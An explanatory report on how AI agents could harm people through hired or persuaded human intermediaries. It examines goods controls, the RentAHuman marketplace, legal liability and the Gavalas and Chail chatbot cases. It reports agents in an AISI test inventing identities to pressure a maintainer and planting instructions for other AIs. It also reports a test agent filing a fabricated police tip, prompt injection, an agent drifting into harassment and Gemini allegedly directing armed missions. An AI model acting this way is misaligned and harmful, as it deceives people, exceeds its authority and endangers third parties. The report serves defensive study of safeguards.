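# Physical-world chokepoints against harm carried out by AI agents through human intermediaries

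## How an AI agent could cause physical harm through a person

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as browsing the web, sending messages, placing orders and making payments, with limited supervision. Most agents have no body, so to move an object they need either a machine they can control or a human intermediary. A human intermediary is a person who carries out physical acts that the agent has requested, paid for or urged, whether or not that person knows the purpose. An agent could in principle cause an injury through a person in the same way that it can send someone out for groceries.

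Some ways of injuring people require goods that governments already watch: medicines, pesticides, made-to-order DNA, and precursors, which are chemicals with ordinary uses that can also be turned into an illegal drug or an explosive. Controls on these goods aim to prevent diversion, the movement of a product from its lawful supply chain to a harmful or illegal use. They work through chokepoints, which are steps that a harmful plan must go through and where someone can check, refuse or report. Most of the rules predate AI agents and were written with human plotters in mind. It is unclear how well they would work when a human customer is following an AI agent's instructions.

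### What agents could do by December 2026

A language model alone only produces text. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research up to the end of August, attributes the power to act to the whole system around the model: the software that turns its outputs into actions, the credentials it holds, the environment it can reach, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. A weak model with broad credentials may have more authority to act than a strong model without them, so whether an agent can hire somebody depends partly on what its user has connected it to.

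An AI agent can easily hire a person if its user has connected a payment card and an account on a freelance platform. The agent can message workers, fill in forms and send the final payment, as Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. At least one marketplace, RentAHuman, advertises itself to agents for this purpose. Most of the known uses are harmless. For example, an agent helping to run a convention paid a person to deliver beer when supplies ran low, according to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*.

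Agents have also tried to deceive people without instructions to do so. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with open internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project and needed the maintainer's approval, so it invented several online identities and used them to press for it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and cautions that it cannot yet tell how likely such conduct is outside testing. Errors in some task instructions made an honest solution look impossible, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

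Zhu and Cai found much better evidence that agents can reach more tools than evidence that they reliably finish tasks, stay within their authority or recover from mistakes. A scheme with several workers and deliveries can fail at many points, but a single errand needs little more than a message and a payment. An agent's unreliability is therefore weak protection against the simplest cases.

### The four links

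Harm through an intermediary requires a harmful aim, a person whom the agent recruits or directs, the goods needed for the act, and the act itself. Blocking any one of these is enough to prevent the harm.

The AI provider has the earliest chance to prevent harm, while the aim is still only text. Companies that host models can refuse requests and close accounts, and some also look for abuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), for example, describes groups that the company tracks for misusing its models. But as Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?*, the provider has logs that tie each request to an account but cannot observe what the agent then does in the world, while the victim sees what the agent does but cannot tell which account is behind it. They propose that an authorised body, such as the police, plant a distinctive signal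 in material the agent will read and then ask the provider to search its logs for that signal within a narrow period. This method does not work for agents whose operators run the model on their own machines, because no provider keeps a log.

Providers can also be slow to notice what their agents have done. On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic agent in an automated test sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip about a murder, and a spam filter stopped it before it reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (bdnews24, from the BBC, 2026). A parcel could be delivered well within the ten weeks Anthropic took to discover the tip.

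At the recruitment link, the hiring platform can screen job postings and freeze payments, and the intermediary can turn the job down. The seller, who knows the product and the buyer, and the courier, who knows the parcel and the address, can intervene at the goods link. Police are usually the last resort before the act, provided that somebody has alerted them. The Philadelphia tip suggests that an agent could also use the police as intermediaries, by sending them to someone's door with a believable false report.

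The intermediary is often the only person present from recruitment to the act. A seller has a few minutes with an order, but the intermediary may have days to notice that the job is strange and can stop at any point.

### Where the harmful aim comes from

In the simplest case, a malicious user intends harm and delegates the work to an agent. So far the large documented examples are digital. The *AI agent systems* page of the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, lists a case in which a Chinese state-linked group reportedly used an Anthropic coding agent to automate 80 to 90 per cent of its intrusions against roughly 30 targets.

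An agent may also depart from its instructions by carrying out a lawful request in a harmful way. Chocron and colleagues give the example of an agent told to stop customers from cancelling. Guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations, so the agent sends more of them, until they amount to harassment. The user never wanted that and may not know about it until someone complains.

A third party can also hijack somebody else's agent. The usual technique is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the agent will read, and the agent treats them as orders. The attacker can also be an AI agent. In the AISI exercise, an agent tried to plant such instructions where other AI systems might read them.

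Researchers disagree about whether to classify this last origin as intentional. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts attacks on AI systems as intentional harm because the attacker means to cause it. Chocron and colleagues count redirection by hostile content as unintentional because the person who deployed the agent is innocent. The user's innocence matters more for interrupting the chain. A user whose agent has gone wrong or been hijacked would want to stop it, so a spending alert or a request for approval might be enough. Those safeguards don't help against a malicious user, because the alerts and requests go to the person who wants the harm.

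### Who carries out the act

An unwitting intermediary does not know that their task is part of a harmful plan. Criminal law calls such a person an innocent agent. Krook notes that an AI agent could divide a plan among several people so that each task looks harmless to the person doing it. Workers on freelance platforms are already used to doing small jobs for strangers without being told why.

Other workers know or suspect that they are helping with a crime and do it for the money. They can be hard to separate from unwitting workers, because some will suspect a crime and choose not to ask. Krook observes that a court may treat this wilful ignorance as guilt. Records that lead back to them and the prospect of prosecution should deter some people in this group.

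Persuaded intermediaries come to want the act, or become more determined to do it, through conversation. Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot that he meant to kill the Queen, and the chatbot called this "very wise". In 2021, British police arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead. Chail was mentally ill, and the chatbot was not an agent in the sense used here, since it hired nobody and bought nothing. But the case shows that a person can act on encouragement from software. Deterrence probably has little effect on someone in Chail's state, and family or friends may be more likely than any seller to notice it.

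### No confirmed case found

A limited search of news coverage and the AI Incident Database, up to early December 2026, found no confirmed case of an autonomous agent recruiting a person who then injured someone else.

That result deserves some caution. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the independent evaluator METR, lists 44 occasions on which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Most come from METR's own tests and from documents that AI companies published, and METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report. An attack through a hired stranger would be even harder to recognise, because the stranger whom police caught might believe that the client was a person.

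The closest cases involve conversations with chatbots. McHugh (2026), in *When The AI Says To Kill*, counts at least a dozen suicides, two murders and a mass shooting in which people have cited a chatbot as a direct or contributing factor. In South Korea, police charged a woman with murder over two deaths and cited her questions to ChatGPT as evidence of intent, according to the OECD's *South Korean Woman Used ChatGPT to Plan Fatal Drug Poisonings* (2026). She used no intermediary, and nothing suggests that the aim was not her own. Each of the four links in the chain has some precedent, but there is no recorded case of the whole chain with an agent at its head.

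### How diversion controls work

Controls on hazardous goods come in a few basic types, and most systems combine several. The types differ in how they handle proxy purchases, where one person buys for another whom the seller never sees.

| Control | What it does | Effect on a proxy purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids sale to the general public | Holds, whoever the buyer is acting for |
| Licence | Requires a permit or prescription before the sale | Holds unless the intermediary already has one |
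| Verification | Makes the seller check the buyer's identity and legitimate use | The identity is genuine; the stated use may be false |
| Limit | Caps what one buyer can obtain | Holds for each buyer separately |
| Record | Makes the seller keep details of the sale | Leads investigators to the intermediary |
| Report | Asks the seller to notify the authorities of a suspicious order | Works only if something about the order looks wrong |

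Bans, licences and limits apply regardless of the buyer's intent, so they lose the least effectiveness when the real customer is hidden. They also place the greatest burden on legitimate trade, because farmers, patients and laboratories have good reasons to want the same products. Customer verification, in which the seller checks who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use, is less of a burden but relies on judgement. Suspicious-transaction reports, in which sellers notify the authorities of orders or attempted orders that look wrong, also rely on judgement. A strict seller will wrongly flag some legitimate orders or customers as suspicious, and a seller who sees too many of these false positives may stop checking carefully.

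Sales records help mainly after the harmful act, or between the purchase and the act if somebody reviews them quickly. They can deter a paid accomplice who understands that the purchase would be traced to them, but not someone who thinks they are running an errand.

Any of these measures can also cause displacement, a shift to other goods, suppliers or methods. Purchases of one product can therefore fall without any reduction in harm.

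### Two tests for any control

The goods test is whether the act needs a controlled good. In 2025 a Danish court sentenced a 22-year-old man to ten months in prison for attacking his former father-in-law with a rubber hammer, an assault he had planned with help from AI, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database's *22-year-old planned hammer attack on father-in-law with help from AI* (2025). The aim was his own and no agent recruited him, but the same point about goods applies when an agent does recruit someone. No shop would question the sale of a hammer, and no sensible law would require it to. The goods link therefore offers no chokepoint for acts of this sort, and only the provider, the hiring platform, the intermediary or the police can interrupt them.

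When the act does need a controlled good, the purpose test is whether anyone checking the sale can tell what the good is for, even though the buyer is a real person with real papers. Sellers commonly look for signs of concealment, such as a false name, an address that does not fit, or a use the customer cannot explain. A paid accomplice may show some of these signs, but an unwitting intermediary shows none, because the name and card are genuine and the customer sincerely believes the explanation. Better identity checks would not help, because the customer is who they claim to be.

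The order itself can still look odd for that customer, and a seller who knows the product may notice. Unwitting buyers also have no reason to lie, so a seller who asks whom the product is for may learn that a stranger on the internet is paying for it.

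## RentAHuman, a marketplace where software hires people

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can find people, give them errands and pay them. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, built it in a day and a half and launched it with Patricia Tani on 1 February 2026, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026). Agents can also hire people through ordinary freelance sites, but those are designed for human clients, while RentAHuman was built for software to use.

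### How the site works

A user connects an agent to the site through either the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools, or an application programming interface (API), which lets any program send the site requests. The agent can then search worker profiles by location, skill and hourly rate. It can message a worker directly, or post a listing, which the site calls a bounty, and choose among the applicants. People can also post tasks by hand through the web page.

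The site holds the payment in escrow while the worker does the job and uploads proof, typically a photo that records the time or place. It releases the money once the agent approves the proof. No person on the hiring side has to look at any of this. An Iranian lawyer who signed up to inspect the site reports in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) that payments run through ordinary cards and bank transfers, although Becher also lists cryptocurrency. Card and bank payments leave records that could lead police to whoever funded a task.

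Workers signed up quickly. The site had about 145,000 within days of its launch, 590,000 by March and 776,000 by July. In early December 2026, RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, reported more than 787,000 profiles. Work has been much scarcer. Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going* reported that within a week of the launch, job seekers had overrun the board where agents were supposed to post tasks. In March there were about 11,300 open bounties, and Tani put the number of completed jobs at more than 5,500. Even if a different person did each job, only about one in a hundred registered workers had done one.

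People are also behind much of the hiring. Liteplo said in October that most tasks come from people who run or use AI agents, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026). That month the site's most visible job in Budapest paid someone $70 to stand in a square for two hours with a sign saying an AI had hired them, though the artist Peter Weiler had posted the task.

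### Rules and moderation

In February 2026, there was little sign that anyone was checking the listings. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) describes requests for up to 100 online accounts with shared passwords, and these listings stayed up for as long as the poster wanted. Several problematic listings carried the site's "certified" badge.

By December, RentAHuman's homepage advised customers to check a worker's "profile verification" before hiring and invited them to "post anything", with no mention of screening tasks. RentAHuman may screen listings without saying so, but the checks it advertises are on workers. In March it was selling verified status for $9.99 a month. It also blocks some countries. When the Iranian lawyer registered, the site displayed a notice that bounties were not available there, so RentAHuman can evidently enforce some rules automatically.

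Older platforms publish rules about the work itself. Taskrabbit's *Community Standards Policy* bars tasks that break the law or create an unreasonable risk to other people, and the company can suspend or close the accounts of people who post them. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *acceptable use policy* bans illegal and harmful uses of its marketplace for small online jobs, and workers can report a bad task through a link. Published rules don't prove that the platforms enforce them, but workers can cite them when they object to a task.

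### What Mehta and Deshkumar found

On 20 February 2026, Mehta and Deshkumar, two independent researchers, downloaded every active public listing on RentAHuman. The 303 listings were all less than three weeks old. They offered 12,049 places in total, because a single listing can hire hundreds of people for the same job.

The site's servers tag each listing with the channel it came through. Of 303 listings, 204 came through the web page, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP, so 99 (32.7 per cent) came from programmatic channels. The number posted by autonomous agents could be lower, because a person can write a short script that posts through the API or approve every message that an agent sends through MCP. It could also be higher, because an agent can operate an ordinary web browser. Some accounts showed signs of automation. The busiest MCP account had posted 20 listings with a median gap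 of 28 seconds, and others reused near-identical titles or asked for results in a form suited only to a program. This is good evidence that software did the posting, but it doesn't show who chose the goal.

The two researchers then separately read all 303 listings and marked each as relevant to security or not. They discussed their disagreements and left out any listing they could not agree on. They sorted the relevant listings into six classes of abuse.

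| Class of abuse | Listings | Median pay per worker | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Create online accounts in bulk |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews under another person's profile |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Photograph a place or confirm a fact by phone |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account |
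| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assist with one-time passwords |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Register with a financial service through a referral link |

The researchers highlight a median pay of $25, but that figure covers all listings, abusive or not, except two jokes, and most of the abusive ones paid less.

None of the six classes covers physical violence or the purchase of hazardous goods. The closest is reconnaissance, which includes a listing that asked a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact face to face. That task could lead to serious harm, but the class also includes a series of calls to a public library about its opening hours and a request to meet a man outside a club in Barcelona with a cold soft drink. In the Barcelona listing, which Krook quotes, the agent explains that the drink is for its own user. The researchers' labels therefore mark tasks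 that could form part of a harmful plan, whether or not such a plan existed.

This kind of abuse is not unique to agents. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found it in about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance site.

Their most encouraging result came from screening the 303 listings with seven simple rules based on keywords and thresholds. The rules flagged 52 listings, and the researchers judged all but one of them abusive. However, the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the listings and tested them on the same set, so the rules' accuracy on new listings is unknown. They also reclassified two borderline listings as abusive after the rules had flagged them. A rule for listings that offer many places at low pay produced 35 of the 52 flags. That rule suits bulk fraud, but an errand to buy one product for one person would not trigger it. The researchers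 accept that a careful poster could get past the rules.

Several of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The six classes add up to 35 listings, but the screening test counts 51 abusive ones. The text states that 295 of the 303 listings were full or partly full, but a table shows 168 still open and 50 cancelled. The 295 looks like a count of filled places, which would be about 2 per cent of the 12,049; another table puts the share at 0.8 per cent. On either figure, hardly anyone had been hired. The paper also reports 24 disagreements between the two coders, which is too many for its agreement score of 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The study is good evidence that abusive listings existed and stayed up, but its percentages are rough and describe one day on a site less than three weeks old.

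*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), a later study with a larger sample, examined 981 listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Two coders read each listing and a third settled their disagreements. Among listings from accounts that the site labels as agents or bots, 75.0 per cent asked for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55.3 per cent from accounts labelled as human. The sample was not random and the study did not measure abuse. Still, one would expect this difference if software hires people mainly for tasks it cannot do itself.

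### Could everyone escape blame?

Krook argues that a court may have nobody to convict when an agent divides a crime among unwitting workers. His analysis mainly concerns UK law, under which a serious crime usually requires both an act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent or knowledge. The workers perform the acts without a guilty state of mind, and the agent cannot have one because the law does not treat it as a person. The developer did not foresee the crime, and the user may have asked only for something lawful, such as making money. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm done by machines whose behaviour their makers could not predict.

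The doctrine of innocent agency normally prevents such a gap. Under it, the unwitting person is the instrument of whoever set the crime in motion, and the instigator is as guilty as if they had acted themselves. In the old English case of *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed part of it to their child, who died. The wife was innocent, and the court convicted the husband of murder. A mistaken belief can also protect the person who acts. In *Cogan and Leak* (1976), the court held a man responsible for a rape that he had induced a friend to commit, even though the friend believed that the woman consented.

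The doctrine requires a guilty person further up the chain. If a user tells an agent to arrange an injury, the user is that person, and Krook agrees that existing law covers the case. Dividing the work among ten innocent workers does not help the user, and the chat logs may be good evidence against the user. Krook's argument is strongest where an agent used criminal means to carry out a lawful instruction. He also applies it to cases where nobody can identify the user, but the law is adequate there and the difficulty is proof.

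Krook considers five scenarios, each involving a user, an agent, a developer and a worker, and finds clear liability in only one of the 20 outcomes. This count makes the liability gap look wider than it is. Five of his nine outcomes without liability are for the agent, which can never be liable. A victim can also get justice without all four parties being guilty.

A user who meant no harm could still be sued for negligence, which requires a breach of a duty of care and harm that the user could have foreseen. Krook doubts that users can foresee much of what an agent does, though he expects this to change as agents' failures become common knowledge. The JURIST commentary raises the same problem, since an agent may write an unlawful instruction that its user never saw and could not have predicted. For now, the victim of an agent that has gone wrong may have a weak claim against its user, and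 there may be no one to prosecute.

Krook's four parties do not include the hiring platform. The JURIST commentary suggests that a platform might avoid responsibility by disclaiming it in its terms of service. But those terms would not bind an injured stranger who never accepted them. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act shields a hosting service from liability for illegal content that it does not know about, but the service loses that protection if it learns of the content and does not act promptly. A specific complaint from a worker could therefore change a platform's legal position as well as alert its staff.

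Krook proposes reforms for each of the human parties and rejects punishing agents, since a user can start a new copy. For users, he suggests an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards, though he concedes it could also apply to legitimate researchers. He also suggests strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for risks that are common knowledge. His model is the Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of an animal known to be dangerous is liable for the harm it does. For developers, he wants courts to infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, and he wants strict liability for risks to society as a whole.

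Workers would also face strict liability for commonly known risks and a duty to take reasonable care when dealing with agents. This is the weakest part of the package. It is fair to expect a worker who receives a large, unexplained transfer of money to ask questions. But a worker given one harmless-looking piece of a plan could take every reasonable care and still not discover the rest. Strict liability would punish the people whom innocent agency protects. Krook notes that when the user is unknown, the police may be tempted to pursue the worker because they can find no one else.

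### What the platform can see

The platform can notice a harmful plan split into separate tasks much more easily than a worker can. It has the account's details, payment information, messages and other listings, so it can connect tasks that look unrelated to the people doing them. But it cannot connect tasks posted from separate accounts or on other sites, and it may not know how the results will be used.

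RentAHuman has passed on little of this information. In the February sample, 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human" in the field meant to show workers what kind of client they have. These included all 99 listings from programmatic channels, even though the servers had recorded the channel correctly. One account had used three different display names. In October, the site still relied on what users declared about themselves, according to iProfesional.

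Mehta and Deshkumar recommend accurate labels, a limit on how fast an account can post, and human approval for listings that look risky because of their price, category or number of places. They also recommend that the agent's software prompt its user for confirmation before hiring anyone for high-risk work. This confirmation helps only if the user means no harm.

For hazardous goods, a rule based on the type of task would probably work better than one based on keywords. RentAHuman could have staff review any request to buy, collect or deliver a medicine, a chemical or a parcel with unknown contents. This would delay some harmless deliveries, because such requests are part of its normal business, and the homepage gives collecting a package as an example task. The workload may not be large, since more than nine in ten listings in February allowed remote work, although the May figures suggest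 that physical tasks may have become more common.

The review would have to happen before a worker starts. Escrow lets the platform freeze the money until the customer approves the job, but by then the worker may have handed over the goods.

### What would let a worker refuse

The worker sees a description, a price and a name that may mean nothing. According to iProfesional, someone in Porto earned €9 by walking in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing gave no reason. The task was probably harmless, but pointless tasks are normal on the site, so workers have little reason to treat a strange request as a warning.

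The worker also has little to gain from asking questions. Payment comes only after approval, so a person who stops halfway to raise a concern may get nothing. Finishing the job doesn't guarantee payment either. One of the two researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as it required and sent proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid. People who need the money, like many of the paid recruits in European sabotage cases, may prefer not to know what a task is for.

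One worker's refusal also achieves very little, because the median listing in February had 29 applications and someone else was usually available. To stop the task, the worker has to report it and the platform has to suspend the listing for everyone. A report link like Amazon Mechanical Turk's would be a start. RentAHuman could also pay workers for their time when they stop and report a task in good faith, so that they don't lose income by reporting it.

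Before accepting a task, a worker would need to know who is legally responsible for it, whether software wrote the listing, what the work is for and who will receive any goods. The platform could require clients to disclose all four. A dishonest client could lie, but the worker could still check the answers, and a shop assistant or pharmacist could ask about them. It would also be more reasonable to hold workers to a duty of care if they had this information. Zhu and Cai found no general protocol for recruiting, paying and verifying human workers in any of the systems they examined, so for now each marketplace decides what to tell its workers. Until that changes, the most useful rule for a worker is probably to refuse to buy or deliver anything for a person whose name they cannot find out.

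## Gavalas v. Google: a chatbot accused of sending a man on armed missions

Workers on RentAHuman act for money, but conversation alone might also turn someone into an intermediary. The most serious allegation of this kind concerns Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, who died by suicide on 2 October 2025. His father, Joel Gavalas, is suing Google. He alleges that the company's chatbot, Gemini, sent his son on armed missions near Miami International Airport and then encouraged him to end his life. No court has tested these claims. (In the United States, anyone in crisis can call or text 988, the national suicide and crisis lifeline.)

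Like Chail's companion chatbot, Gemini was not working as an AI agent. But if the allegations are true, it got a person to go to a particular place and use force, which an agent with a harmful aim would need to do.

### What the family alleges

Gavalas worked in his father's debt relief business and was going through a divorce. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, says he had no history of mental illness. He began using Gemini in August 2025 for ordinary things such as shopping advice and video games. On 12 August he tried its voice mode, which responds to emotion in the user's voice, and within days he was paying $250 a month for a more capable model. According to the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, an account of the complaint, the chatbot then took on a persona he had not asked for. By September it was calling him its husband.

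The conversations allegedly grew into a story in which the chatbot was a captive and Gavalas had to free it. On 29 September he drove about 90 minutes to a storage facility near the airport, carrying knives. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) describes his alleged instructions to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot and leave no witnesses. The robot was supposed to become the chatbot's body. On 1 October he returned to look for a different body in a storage room, but that mission also failed. He died on 2 October.

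Nobody else was harmed, because no truck arrived. The headline of O'Brien (2026), *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, credits Gavalas with resisting the call to violence, but the article describes a truck that never appeared. The companies and addresses were real, but the delivery was apparently fictional. If so, a false detail prevented the violence, not a safeguard. More accurate models will make fewer such mistakes.

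### Google's reply and the state of the case

Google described the conversations as fantasy role-play. It said Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. It also conceded that its models are not perfect. The family's lawyers allege that Gavalas once asked Gemini directly whether this was role-play and that it answered no. Both accounts could be accurate, since the conversations lasted about two months.

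The complaint does not include full transcripts, according to the Miami Herald, so it is hard to tell whether the chatbot or its user introduced each part of the story. The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit*, which draws partly on transcripts seen by the Wall Street Journal, gives the complaint some outside support because it also describes missions with real addresses.

Joel Gavalas filed the suit in federal court in San Jose, California, on 4 March 2026, and Google asked the court to dismiss it in May. Google argued that the complaint criticises the chatbot's design but is really about what it wrote, and that product liability law covers tangible goods, not ideas, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). It also said the father had no basis for his claims under California's unfair competition law, as Mealey's' *Product Liability,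 UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports. In a July reply brief, covered in MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), Google called Gemini's refusals a matter of editorial judgement and relied on the First Amendment.

Google's argument is weaker here than it would be in a case about a novel, because Gemini allegedly told one man to go to a real address with a weapon, whereas a novel is the same for every reader. The argument would be strong for a novel because a court that punished dark fiction would threaten a great deal of lawful writing.

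In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a suit with similar claims to go forward against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). That decision does not bind the court in California.

A limited search of legal news found nothing later than the July brief as of early December 2026, so Google's motion was probably still pending. A win for the father at this stage would not prove his account, because a court deciding such a motion assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true.

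### Chail had a plan before he had a chatbot

The evidence about Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, is much firmer. He pleaded guilty, and the judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence before sentencing him. That judge, Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, set out the order of events in detail:

| Date in 2021 | Event |
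|---|---|
| Early in the year | Chail forms a plan to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre |
| February to April | He applies for military and police jobs, some of them to get closer to the royal family |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika, an app for creating AI companions |
| 5 December | He tells his companion, Sarai, that he is an assassin |
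| 25 December | Police arrest him in the castle grounds |

Chail therefore started using the chatbot more than three weeks after he got the weapon, but it may still have made the attack more likely. When he asked about acting earlier than planned, it reassured him. The prosecution's psychiatrist thought its supportive replies may have strengthened his intentions, and another thought his loneliness and depression made him especially vulnerable to encouragement.

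Krook goes further and writes that the judge found the chatbot's words to be part of the reason for the crime, but the sentencing remarks contain no such finding. Hilliard reported the psychiatrists' views and accepted that Chail had become psychotic by December, with delusions involving the chatbot. He also found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill.

But the chatbot had also told Chail that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted that remembering this led Chail to give up. Chail received nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital, and a further five years on licence.

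### Encouragement and direction

Chail would still have had a target and a crossbow without Replika, though perhaps less resolve. If the complaint is accurate, Gavalas would have had no reason to go to the airport without Gemini. Encouragement makes an existing danger worse, while direction creates a new one. An agent would need to give direction to get a stranger to carry out its own plan.

Under UK law, Krook explains, anyone who intentionally encourages a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. In *R v Giannetto* (1997), the Court of Appeal regarded even the words "oh goody" as enough encouragement if a man says them on hearing that someone plans to kill his wife. Someone in Gavalas's position would not count as a wholly unwitting intermediary, because a man who takes knives to a meeting and expects to leave no witnesses knows that he may hurt people, even if everything he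 believes about why he is there is false.

Direction should be easier to detect than encouragement because the warning sign is in the chatbot's own output. Google could have noticed that Gemini was sending Gavalas to a real address to attack a truck without knowing what he believed. When a chatbot encourages a user instead, the main sign is in the user's messages, and the provider has to judge whether someone who claims to be an assassin means it.

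One lawsuit and one conviction support only modest general claims. Chail's case shows that a person with a violent plan can confide in a chatbot and get approval, but not how much the approval mattered, because the court did not have to decide that and Chail did not testify. Gavalas's case would be better evidence that a chatbot can direct a person's actions, but the claim that it directed his is still an allegation. Both men were in distress, so neither case is much evidence of whether software could talk someone who isn't in distress into violence.

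Two cases also can't show how common this is. They became public because they ended badly, and there is no count of similar conversations that ended harmlessly. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) describes a wave of suits alleging that chatbots inspired violent acts. Those suits don't settle the question either, because some concern attacks that users planned themselves and the allegations are untested.

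### Knives and a crossbow

Gavalas's missions fail the goods test because knives are ordinary household items. Controls on precursors and medicines may help prevent some suicides, but his missions involved neither. The family's lawyers also allege that Gemini advised him to buy weapons illegally and offered to find a dealer. None of the news reports says that he bought any, and an illegal dealer would not have checked his purpose.

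The crossbow is a less clear case. It is plainly a weapon, but an adult in Britain could buy one without a licence. The purpose test probably wouldn't have stopped Chail either. He had the crossbow sent to a workplace, as many people do with parcels. He was also hiding his plan from almost everyone, so he would presumably have lied to a seller who asked what it was for.

Before he bought the crossbow, Chail had tried to get a gun illegally online. Hilliard does not say why the attempt failed, but Britain's strict gun laws probably made it harder. If so, this control on goods helped by diverting him to a less dangerous weapon. Requiring a licence for crossbows might have delayed him further, and an official would have dealt with him before the purchase.

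### Who else could have noticed

Gavalas worked alongside his father every day, so his father should have been among the first to notice a change. But Gemini allegedly told Gavalas that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. Chail told his family he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines, and wrote in his journal that he had lied to nearly everyone except his chatbot. He sent a video announcing the attack to his sister and about thirty other people, but only four minutes before he surrendered. Relatives can do little if the person has stopped confiding in them, and the clearest evidence may then be only in the provider's logs.

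Security guards can stop someone only after the person has arrived. Chail had been in the castle grounds for about two hours when an officer saw him (BBC, 2023), though few places are better protected than a royal residence at Christmas. A storage company has no reason to expect an armed visitor looking for a robot, and nothing in the news coverage suggests that anyone had warned the company in this case.

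A newer lawsuit points to school software as another possible monitor. In November 2026 a North Carolina family sued Google, alleging that Gemini had helped their 13-year-old daughter plan her suicide on a school laptop. Their lawyers allege in the EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) that the chatbot did not alert her parents or the school. The girl survived. According to a summary of the complaint in Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), the school's own monitoring software flagged a document and alerted staff, who were able to intervene.

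These claims are also unproven. If they are true, the school's software worked because it was separate from the chatbot and warned adults who could act. Schools can monitor this way because they own the laptops and look after the children who use them. An adult like Gavalas would have to agree to monitoring beforehand, perhaps by naming a relative for the provider to contact in an emergency.

### Does the provider have to warn anyone?

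According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged Gavalas's account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it, even after he uploaded photos of knives. The ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* also reports an accusation that Google failed to build in alerts for psychosis and suicidal thinking. Edelson told O'Brien it is not clear whether the most alarming conversations reached Google's human reviewers.

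The number of flags means little without knowing what triggers one and how many a typical account collects. But if Gemini repeatedly referred Gavalas to a hotline, as Google says in its defence, the system had repeatedly detected signs of distress. The main problem was probably the response rather than detection, because a referral leaves the next step to a person who may no longer be able to judge what is real.

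Google could have ended the story, suspended the account, asked an employee to read the conversation or contacted the police. All of these have drawbacks. A novelist writing a thriller could set off the same flags, an unexpected police visit can frighten or endanger someone who is ill, and a user who is deeply attached to a chatbot may be distressed to lose it.

Suspending an account may not be enough either. In June 2025 OpenAI identified the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a user in Canada, as furthering violence. O'Brien reports that the company considered alerting the police but did not, and that she got around its ban with a second account. In February 2026 she killed eight people in British Columbia.

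US law does not yet have a settled rule for what a provider should do in such a case. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told the Miami Herald that no common-law rulings set expectations for how developers should design chatbots, warn customers or respond to troubling conversations. She expects a court will eventually have to decide whether companies have a duty to protect their users.

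The closest model is the California Supreme Court's 1976 *Tarasoff* decision, which requires psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. The comparison is imperfect because a therapist knows the patient and usually learns who is at risk, whereas Google has a vast number of users and Gavalas's alleged targets were whoever arrived with the truck.

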